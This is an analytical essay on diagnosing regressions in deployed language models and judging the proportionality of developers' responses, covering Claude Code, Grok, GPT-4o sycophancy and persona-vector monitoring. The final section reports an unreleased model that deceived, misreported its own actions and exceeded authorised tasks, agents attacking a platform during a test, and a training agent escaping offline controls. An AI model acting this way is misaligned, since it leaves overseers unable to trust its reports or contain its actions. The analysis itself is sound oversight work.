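Here *r* is the failure rate. The first subscript stands for the weights and the second for the prompt, with 0 meaning old and 1 meaning new.

When new weights and a new prompt together raise the rate of a behaviour from 2% to 12%, the share of the increase attributed to each can depend on which is installed first. If an engineer installs the weights first, the rate rises to 4% and then to 12% when the prompt is added, so the prompt seems responsible for 8 of the 10 extra percentage points. If the prompt goes in first, the rate rises to 3% and then to 12%, so the weights seem responsible for 9. Both measurements are correct, so there is no single answer to which layer caused the increase. Reversing either change would remove most of it, since restoring the old prompt brings the rate down to 4% and restoring the old weights brings it down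 to 3%.

The size of the interaction depends on whether one expects the separate effects to add or multiply. The new prompt alone raises the rate by half and the new weights alone double it, so the predicted rate for both together is 5% if the effects add and 6% if they multiply. The observed rate of 12% is well above both.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than detecting the regression. By the usual sample-size formula, about 100 independent replies from each version are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 12%. Detecting the 7-point interaction with the same power takes about 310 replies for each of the four combinations, because its estimate includes the sampling error of four rates. If five layers changed at once, there would be 32 combinations to test.

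Real systems show the same pattern. Anthropic warned at the launch of Opus 4.7 that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results, because those models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas Opus 4.7 takes them literally. So a badly worded line in a prompt could be harmless for a year and cause problems only when the weights change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares two prompts, EXAM and UMBRELA, across successive versions of several model families. In nearly every family, new versions lost far more of their predecessors' abilities with EXAM than with UMBRELA. Two customers with different prompts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same upgrade had made the model worse.

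Harnesses interact with weights too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models in each of four harnesses. On 45 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in a harness called Codex CLI but lost by 32% to 63% in one called OpenCode. They also recorded how often an attempt ended normally with a result that could be graded, and calculated how far each pairing departed from what its parts would predict:

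*v*ₘₕ − *v*ₘ − *v*ₕ + *v*

where *v*ₘₕ is the rate for model *m* in harness *h*, *v*ₘ and *v*ₕ are the averages for that model and that harness, and *v* is the overall average. (In the example above, this gives 1.75 points for the new version instead of 7, because the averages already include part of the interaction.) Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below the prediction on software repair but 14.4 points above it on a test of long-context planning. Over six benchmarks the departures almost cancelled out, leaving 0.1 points, so the average hid both effects.

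Kimi also scored about 70 out of 100 on a set of multi-day work tasks in OpenCode, but only 12 in both Codex CLI and another harness, Pi CLI. MiniMax scored 58 and 63 in the same two harnesses, so the problem lies in combining Kimi with them. Someone might wrongly blame Kimi without seeing its OpenCode score, or the harnesses without seeing MiniMax's scores.

### Reading traits inside the model

A developer can also measure a trait such as sycophancy in the model's internal activity, using a direction in that activity called a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers find this direction by subtracting the model's average activity without the trait from its average activity with it. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for false agreement and praise. The further the activity behind a new reply lies in that direction, the more strongly the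 trait is present. Outsiders can use this method only with open-weight models, because it requires access to the model's internals.

To find the cause, the developer has to combine these readings with the swaps described above. If the sycophancy reading rises when the new weights are given the same questions with no system prompt, the change is probably in the weights. A high reading alone doesn't identify the cause, because a prompt can raise it too. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that internal scores for a trait rose roughly in line with how much of it the system prompt called for.

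The method is still new. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) covers only four traits, and its procedure can't find a trait until the model writes coherent text that clearly expresses it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of one model's traits applies to other models or remains accurate after fine-tuning. The uncertainty about fine-tuning is a serious gap because developers would often use the map to compare a model before and after it. Kaplan's readings also changed when the model's answers got no worse, so such readings are best treated as leads to confirm by testing the model's behaviour.

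### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. It says it immediately confirmed that its API and the servers that run the model were unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes.

| Change | Layer | Live | Models affected |
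|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Harness | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | Harness | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of messages | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because Opus 4.6 in high mode sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent on most tasks but much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and after a month the company reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong trade-off. Its tests had detected the drop in intelligence but had not shown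 how much users would mind it.

The second change contained a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see on each turn why it made its previous edits. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, to make resuming cheaper. The bug cleared it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. As Claude continued working, it lost the record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

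The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. When it later ran its automated code review on the faulty change with enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

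The third change was a response to Opus 4.7's tendency to be wordier than its predecessor, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic tried to curb this through training, product design and the system prompt, where it added a line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line four days after release.

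The wordiness therefore came from the weights, and the loss of quality came from the prompt. Anthropic says the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have had a smaller effect in a different prompt. The line also affected older models that didn't have the problem it was meant to solve. Anthropic has since told its engineers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

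A 3% drop is hard to detect. If a model normally passes 70% of an evaluation's tasks and "3%" means 3 percentage points, detecting the drop takes about 3,800 independent tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't give the evaluation's size or margin of error, or say how much the other two changes lowered quality, so outsiders can't work out how much of the trouble each change caused.

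Because the changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a general decline. But the table shows that none of the three changes was live between 10 and 16 April. A customer who had installed the fixed version and ran the same tasks every day might have seen quality recover and then drop again, which would be hard to attribute to a slow decline in the weights.

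Some users investigated for themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit Anthropic's three causes, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims. A Reddit user also reported that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. This user's workaround improved the output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the workaround countered five habits at once and the user blamed training for some of them.

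One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save money, rather than to reduce delays as it said. The motive would matter for trust in the company, but the bug was in the harness either way.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* observes that when users think a model has declined, the cause is often a change in tools or infrastructure. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found a larger effect from the model than from the harness. The overall pass rate varied by 16.8 percentage points across 12 models with the harness fixed, while changing the harness moved it by 4.9 points for one model and 7.2 for another. Part of that difference arises because 12 options will usually spread more widely than the three or five harnesses compared. The two findings are also compatible, because weights may explain most of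 the difference between one company's model and another's, while a product's developers can change its prompt and harness every week, which gives those layers many more chances to cause a sudden regression.

### What xAI said about Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X as @grok. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to innocuous questions. Gizmodo reported that, according to xAI, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process.

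xAI's explanation fits the evidence. The behaviour started suddenly, concerned one topic, and appeared whatever users had asked, as one would expect from a line placed before every conversation. Grok itself told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, as SpaceDaily reported. That is weaker evidence than it seems. A model can read its system prompt, so the answer may have been accurate, but models also invent explanations for their own behaviour. The prompt may not explain everything Grok said that week, either. It also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

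A more serious incident followed on 8 July, when @grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, saying the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had brought old instructions back into the prompt. xAI then ran ablations to find the lines responsible and named three, which Willison (2025) quotes. They were instructions to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

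xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. This is a plausible mechanism, and ablation is the right method. But the statement gives no failure rates with and without each line, so nobody outside the company can check how much each contributed.

Another possible cause was a change xAI had made to Grok's published system prompt a few days before the incident. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Neither instruction is among the three that xAI later named. xAI's ablations may have ruled them out, or the published instructions may have made the other lines more dangerous. Removing one line at a time from the full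 prompt could show such an effect only in part. To find out, xAI would have had to test the published instructions and the old lines separately and together, as in the two-by-two example.

xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model also goes further than the evidence. If removing the lines stopped the behaviour, the lines were necessary for it, but that doesn't make the weights irrelevant. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. The weights determined what Grok would write when told to be engaging and match the tone of a thread, and another model might only have been rude. To support its claim, xAI would have had to show that other models gave similar replies when given the same prompt and threads. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated failures to its training material as well as its instructions.

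The next fault came from another layer. xAI's newer model, Grok 4, has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and repeated the name, xAI explained (Willison, 2025). It also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this and, according to a note in the new prompt, was also working on "a fix to the underlying model" (The Decoder, 2025).

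### A controlled test of a prompt

xAI investigated its prompt under pressure, after the damage. Jeong includes a planned experiment in M-CARE to show how far a prompt alone can change a model's behaviour. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Mutual cooperation earned each player three points a round, and mutual betrayal earned each of them one. After every round there was an 85% chance of another.

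The players played 10 games without special instructions. For another 10, Jeong told one player to "win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other never to lose and to defend carefully. Cooperation fell from about 95% to about 20%, although neither instruction mentioned betrayal. The aggressive player won more games, but mutual betrayal lowered the players' combined score.

Since the weights and rules stayed the same, the instructions must have caused the change. A fall this large is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few games. But Jeong added both instructions at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. In a follow-up, an aggressive Haiku played Sonnet, a larger Claude model, which had no instructions. They cooperated in 46 rounds and betrayed each other in 56, so the effect was weaker when only one side had been told to compete.

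The weights also affected cooperation. Without any instructions, Mistral 7B always cooperated with a copy of itself, while two copies of Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 53% of rounds. Because Llama cooperates less to begin with, an instruction that removes most of Haiku's cooperation has less to remove in Llama.

Jeong also ranks five games by how strongly instructions affected play, from 0.75 for the prisoner's dilemma to 0.10 for chess. He concludes that prompts have less influence when a model has many possible moves and knows the game well. The ranking doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. In chess, the share of draws rose by 24 percentage points, from 56% to 80%. In Codenames, a word game, the share of ambitious clues rose by 22 points. Yet after rescaling, Codenames scored 0.35 and chess only 0.10. Jeong says the exact distances between games mean little, but the order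 of these two games also depends on the rescaling. He acknowledges that most of the work used one family of models, and that results from games may not predict how prompts affect behaviour in ordinary products.

### Time course and location

Grok's regressions came from its instructions and GPT-4o's from its training, so a sudden onset doesn't show which layer caused the problem. A steady rate doesn't show this either. The table gives an example of each combination, with invented examples marked by an asterisk.

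| Location | Tendency | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gemma's distress when users reject its answers | GPT-4o's flattery after the April 2025 update |
| System prompt | Needless refusals caused by a line present since launch* | Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 |
| Harness | Kimi K2.7's low scores in two harnesses | Claude Code's lost reasoning in March 2026 |
| Serving stack | Errors at busy times every evening since launch* | Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025 |
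| User's context | Sycophancy that builds up in long conversations | A hoax that starts to appear in search results* |

Both chronic tendencies and acute regressions can come from the weights, the prompt or the surrounding software, but the date of onset helps to locate the cause. If a snapshot's behaviour changes on a day when the developer released no new weights, the cause is almost certainly elsewhere. A change on the day of a release could come from the weights, the prompt or the harness, because developers often change all three at once, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

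### Whether prompt faults are shallow and weight faults deep

Prompts are much quicker to change than weights, but this does not necessarily mean that faults in the prompt are superficial and faults in the weights are deep. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong compares a prompt change to non-invasive treatment and full fine-tuning to chemotherapy. In M-CARE, he calls treating a fault in the weights through the prompt alone "palliative at best".

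This is mostly right as a rule about what it takes to remove a cause. Instructions also can't override every tendency in the weights. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions, but that Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A prompt that suppresses a trained habit has to stay in place, and the habit may return when a customer uses the same weights with a different prompt.

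The rule doesn't reliably predict how harmful a behaviour is. A few lines of instructions led Grok to praise Hitler in public, which was more harmful than the mentions of goblins that came from the weights of OpenAI's models. A "palliative" fix can also be effective. In one of Jeong's own cases, an agent received 76 ambiguous instructions in a month and never asked for clarification, which he attributes to training. After its user added an instruction to ask, none of its work needed redoing in a 10-day trial. The evidence is weak because it comes from the agent's own report, but if it is accurate, the user got what they needed without any change to the weights.

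Some faults in the weights may also be shallower than they look. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that the narrow fine-tuning behind emergent misalignment does not build a new character. Fine-tuning can have the effect of adding a constant vector *b* to the model's internal activity. If *b* = α*v*, where *v* is a persona vector that existed before the fine-tuning and α is a number, then fine-tuning has the same effect as a researcher adding that vector by hand, and subtracting it should suppress the trait. It did so in the experiments the paper cites. The equation is an idealisation, since fine-tuning can change a model in many other ways. But together with the finding that system prompts move the same internal scores, it suggests that prompting and training can sometimes produce a trait by similar routes.

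A faulty prompt can also affect models after the developer removes it. xAI removed the July instructions after 16 hours, but by then the replies were on the web, where Grok 4's searches found them. OpenAI's goblin references spread more directly, through the training data of later models. A developer that deletes a faulty instruction should therefore check whether its products have stored, published or trained on what the model wrote while the instruction was in use.

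## Whether the intervention was proportionate

A developer that has found the faulty layer can usually respond in several ways. OpenAI could have stopped ChatGPT from mentioning goblins by forbidding the word in a prompt, retiring the personality that used it most, retraining the model or withdrawing it. Withdrawal would have worked best, but millions of people would have lost a useful product because of a harmless word.

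### The range of responses

The table lists seven responses, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The speeds are approximate and are based on what developers managed in 2025 and 2026.

| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Main side effect | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Immediate | Full, except for harm done meanwhile | The fault continues | Harmless habits and unclear evidence |
| Disclose | Hours to days | None | Some people may exploit the fault | Faults users can avoid once they know |
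| Patch the prompt | Hours | Full, within hours | Other behaviour may change | Faults in a prompt, and urgent relief for others |
| Roll back | About a day, or weeks across several clouds | High | Users lose the newer version's improvements | Regressions with a good earlier version |
| Retire a feature | Days to weeks | High | People who liked it lose it | Faults concentrated in that feature |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | High, if the old weights survive | New habits may appear | Tendencies in the weights |
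| Withdraw the model | A day, plus any notice period | High at first, lower once users have moved on | Users' work and routines break | Severe harm that nothing milder prevents |

A developer that only watches a model is ignoring the problem unless someone keeps measuring the behaviour and has decided what result would trigger action.

Disclosure can accompany any other intervention. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little in its release notes. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. Telling users about flattery protects them less than telling them about a broken feature, because they often can't tell when a particular reply is flattering them.

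A developer can also soften an intervention by letting users opt out of it. When OpenAI told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins in Codex, it published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. The opt-out was sensible because the habit was harmless, but it would make no sense for a model that gave dangerous medical advice.

None of the seven responses makes up for harm already done. After fixing Claude Code in April 2026, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which partly compensated those who had used up their allowance on worse answers. It also promised to roll out any change that might make the model less intelligent gradually, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before it spreads further. A fault that reaches 1% of users before someone notices it needs a much smaller response than one that reaches everybody.

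### A test from law and public health

Courts in Germany and the European Union use a proportionality test to decide whether a public authority has gone too far. A measure with a legitimate aim must be suitable, meaning it helps to achieve the aim; necessary, meaning no milder measure would work as well; and balanced, meaning the benefit justifies the burden.

Public-health officials reason similarly about quarantine. Confining people is suitable only if the disease spreads between them, and it is unnecessary if masks would stop the disease equally well. Even if nothing milder works, the harm of confining a whole city would outweigh the benefit of preventing a few colds.

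This test is borrowed from other fields, and applying it to a model's behaviour is not an established practice in AI. Whether a response is suitable depends mostly on where the cause lies, since restoring old weights can't repair a server. Whether it is necessary often depends on how widespread the fault is, because removing a single feature may be enough if the fault is confined to that feature. The balance depends on how severe the harm is, how many people are affected and what they would lose from the intervention.

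A milder measure rules out a stronger one only if it works as well. Suppose a prompt patch would prevent 70% of bad replies and a rollback would prevent 95%. The patch is enough if the bad replies just mention goblins, but if they encourage suicide, the developer should use it only until the rollback is ready.

Courts developed the proportionality test to restrain the state, so it mainly identifies overreaction. German constitutional law also prohibits the state from doing too little when it has a duty to protect people. Developers need an equivalent rule because choosing to leave a fault in place also harms people.

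A fair judgement of a decision uses only what the developer knew or could easily have found out at the time. Suppose complaints suggest a 30% chance that an update has made a model encourage self-harm. A rollback would do 1 unit of harm, and leaving a real fault in place would do 10. The expected harm from waiting is 3 units, so the developer should roll back, even though there is a 70% chance that the rollback will prove needless. A precaution that fully prevents the harm from a fault is worthwhile when the probability of the fault exceeds the harm done by the precaution divided by the harm done by the fault, which here is 10%.

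A developer should be judged on what it could easily have found out as well as what it knew, because otherwise it could excuse any mistake by not looking. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI thought it had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on its expert testers' subjective impressions. But it could also have delayed the launch for a few days and measured what was bothering them. Users already had a working version, so the delay would have done them little harm. The launch was therefore a mistake even on the evidence available at the time, though a less obvious one than it looks in hindsight.

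### Rolling back before the cause is known

OpenAI acted on GPT-4o before it fully understood the fault. Four days after starting the rollback, it was still working out what had gone wrong. The argument for acting in this order has five premises:

1. The fault is harming people now and will keep harming them while engineers look for the cause.
2. The developer has an earlier version in which the fault was absent or much rarer.
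3. The fault comes from something the rollback will reverse.
4. Losing the newer version's improvements for a while does less harm than the fault.
5. The developer can bring the newer version back if the rollback proves to be a mistake.

If all five hold, the developer should roll back the update at once and investigate afterwards. It doesn't need to know which change did the damage, because the rollback reverses all of them. Similarly, when a patient develops a rash after starting a new drug, doctors often stop the drug before they know which ingredient is responsible.

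The argument gets stronger as the diagnosis takes longer. Let *D* be the number of days the diagnosis will take, *h* the daily harm from the fault, and *q* the probability that a rollback removes it. Let *b* be the newer version's daily benefit over the older one, and *c* the one-off cost of switching back and forth. Rolling back now is better than waiting if

*D*(*qh* − *b*) > *c*

Suppose *h* is 10, *b* is 2, *c* is 12 and *q* is 0.8. The rollback then saves 6 units a day, so it is worthwhile if the diagnosis will take more than two days. If *q* is only 0.2, the rollback saves nothing, however long the diagnosis takes.

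The date of onset is often the best evidence about *q*. Complaints about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, the day Anthropic changed how it spread traffic between servers. Reversing that routine change would probably have had few drawbacks and brought the share of misrouted requests back towards 0.8%, although the underlying fault would have remained.

A few weeks later, Anthropic did act without a full diagnosis. It reversed a change to token selection for Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the suspected bug there. It also replaced the approximate calculation with an exact one, accepting what it calls a "minor efficiency impact". Because the loss of efficiency was so small, a modest suspicion was enough to justify the change.

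The argument fails when there is no good earlier version to restore. Restoring the previous release doesn't help if it had the same chronic tendency, and a new product has no previous release. Sometimes the developer has already retired the old version, or the newer one contains a security fix that users can't safely lose.

Users may also have adapted to the faulty version. The blog post *The User Adaptation Trap*, on tianpan.co, describes people who add phrases such as "be critical" to their prompts to counter an overly agreeable model. After a rollback, the same phrases make a balanced model needlessly harsh, so the developer gets a second wave of complaints from a different group of users. The mechanism is plausible, but the post gives no measurements for its claim that many users had adapted to GPT-4o's flattery before the rollback in April 2025, and they had only a few days to do so.

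Adaptation matters more the longer a version has been live, which is another reason to roll back early. The post suggests looking for longer prompts and more corrections, such as "that's not what I meant", after an update. A developer that sees these can warn users before rolling back and tell them which instructions to remove. Adaptation can be a good reason to leave a fault alone if it is harmless, but it is a weak reason if the fault is dangerous.

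### How long the fixes took

The table measures each interval from the start of the fault to the start of the main fix. For the goblins, the interval starts when OpenAI first noticed the pattern, though the habit may have begun earlier.

| Fault | Start | Fix | Days | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | Rollback, 28 April | 3 to 4 | Proportionate |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Default restored, 7 April | 34 | Under-reaction |
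| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Bug fixed, 10 April | 15 | Slow but defensible |
| Claude Code's length limit | 16 April 2026 | Line removed, 20 April | 4 | Proportionate |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Routing fixed, 4 September | 30 | Under-reaction from 29 August |
| Goblins | November 2025 | Personality retired, mid-March 2026 | About 120 | Watching was proportionate, but the search for the cause started late |

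The intervals would be longer if they ended when the fix reached everyone. GPT-4o's rollback took about another day. The rollout of the routing fix to Anthropic's own platform finished on 16 September, 42 days after the fault began.

Once the updated GPT-4o was live, OpenAI's response to its flattery passed all three parts of the test. The rollback was suitable because it reversed the update. The prompt patch was milder and, by OpenAI's account, reduced much of the harm, but a partial remedy wasn't enough for a model that encouraged impulsive actions. Users lost only a few days' worth of improvements. Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether would have been an over-reaction, because a better version was ready to use.

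The change to Claude Code's reasoning effort is the clearest under-reaction in the table, although it began as an over-reaction. Anthropic lowered the default for everyone, but the interface appeared to freeze only for some users. A clearer sign that the model was still working might have stopped the interface from looking frozen, but it would not have shortened the wait or reduced token use.

When users complained, Anthropic tried milder remedies before it reversed the change. It added a notice at startup and a selector for the effort level, and brought back "ultrathink", an option for deeper reasoning. These remedies were reasonable for a week or two, but they failed because most people kept the default. Restoring the old default would have been quick and easy to undo, and people who preferred speed could still have chosen medium effort. Anthropic's best defence is that it found the early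 complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, but its own tests had already shown a small drop in intelligence.

Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug that erased Claude's reasoning. Turning off the feature that contained it would have done little harm, since the feature only made idle sessions cheaper to resume. But Anthropic didn't know which feature to turn off, and reverting every recent change to Claude Code would have been a much larger step. Complaints about the lower reasoning effort also made it hard to see that a second fault had begun.

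Anthropic removed the length limit as soon as one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Reacting to a single noisy result can be tampering, but weaker evidence was acceptable here because the worst outcome was that answers would become wordier again. A retraining run would have needed far better evidence because it costs more and takes much longer to undo.

Ordinary tests could hardly have caught the routing fault before 29 August. The spike in complaints that day gave Anthropic good reason to act, but the company took six more days to fix the routing. Letting engineers read users' conversations freely might have sped up the search, but it would have seriously intruded on everyone's privacy, and reversing that day's traffic change would not have required reading them.

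OpenAI was right not to rush to intervene over a harmless word. However, the sharp rise in its use in November 2025 was a reason to look for the cause early, because a training process that can spread a harmless habit can also spread a dangerous one. A few days of one researcher's time that month might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5.

Retiring the "Nerdy" personality is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't say it did this because of the goblins. If that was the only reason, the step was excessive, since a line in Nerdy's prompt could have discouraged the word "goblin" and kept the personality available to people who liked it.

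### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Users complained about losing GPT-4o, and many found the new model cold. On Sunday Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would come back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. It had returned by Wednesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), though at first only for subscribers to the paid Plus plan, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*.

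Altman called it "a mistake" to suddenly remove a model that people depended on in their work. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the reversal to the backlash over GPT-5's colder manner. GPT-4o had been available for about 15 months, so people had far more time to get used to it than to the April update.

The sudden withdrawal fails the test of necessity because OpenAI could have made GPT-5 the default and kept GPT-4o as an option for a few months, with a set removal date. Subscribers later told OpenAI that they had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

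OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. It gave three reasons: only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered more warmth and more control over tone, and having fewer old models would let the company concentrate on the ones most people used. GPT-4o remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

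The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), so most users could not have chosen it. And if 400 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would still be 400,000 people.

Many of those who remained were unhappy. TechRadar reported renewed anger among the model's devoted users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some began building their own substitutes and includes a psychologist's explanation of why people found it so hard to give the model up.

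OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement, but there is a case for one. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its successor in Kirgis and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's October 2025 figures from clinicians also imply that GPT-4o gave about 1.6 to 2.1 times as many undesired answers as the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. Altman said that many people use ChatGPT as "a sort of therapist or life coach" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). An agreeable model can harm those people, and they may be the most reluctant to give it up.

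A small group can suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose that the people who stayed with GPT-4o were ten times as likely as other users to be vulnerable, and that the model failed vulnerable people twice as often as other models did. Then the people who stayed, 0.1% of users, would suffer about 2% of those failures. Both multipliers are illustrative, since nobody has published data on who stayed.

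People tend to like flattery even when it harms them, so users' preference for GPT-4o doesn't defeat the case for withdrawing it. A better objection is that the withdrawal could itself hurt people who had grown attached to the model, and that some would move to home-made versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also had milder options, such as sending conversations that showed signs of distress to a safer model and leaving GPT-4o available for creative writing.

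Whether the timing was right depends on why OpenAI retired the model. If the aim was to simplify the product, the retirement was proportionate, though two weeks' notice was short for people who had already said they needed more time. It would have been an under-reaction to a safety problem, since the model stayed in ChatGPT for six months after its return and remained in the API after that. OpenAI's actions fit its stated reasons better than they fit an undeclared safety concern.

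A developer that retires a model for safety reasons should say so. Users can then dispute the evidence, and customers who use the same model through the API can decide whether to stop too.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can avoid most of the disruption of withdrawing a model by never releasing it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

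The model had improved in that it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. Training that rewards a model for persisting may also make it more likely to continue without permission, so the improvement and the regression could have had the same cause.

OpenAI also had a better version to keep. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that summer, the company built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra was safe, because after 50 cases without a failure, the true rate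 could still be as high as 6%. The UK AI Security Institute also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, as Mint reports.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was suitable because it kept the faults away from customers. Whether it was necessary depends on the fault. OpenAI could have addressed the unauthorised actions by changing the harness so that the model had to ask before using certain tools. The false reports had no such simple remedy, because people hand long tasks to an agent to avoid watching every step, and a warning that its account may be wrong would force them to check everything. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they mainly lost time. The decision was proportionate on the published evidence, but the press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

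The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, made after GPT-4o's flattery, to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI kept that promise even though the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks.

OpenAI's response to another incident that month was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, although the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A pause that wide would be excessive for a fault in one model, but it is easier to justify for a gap in the controls, because any capable model trained behind them might have found it.

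OpenAI planned to keep the shelved model's base and put it through more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems, with their internet access cut off, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

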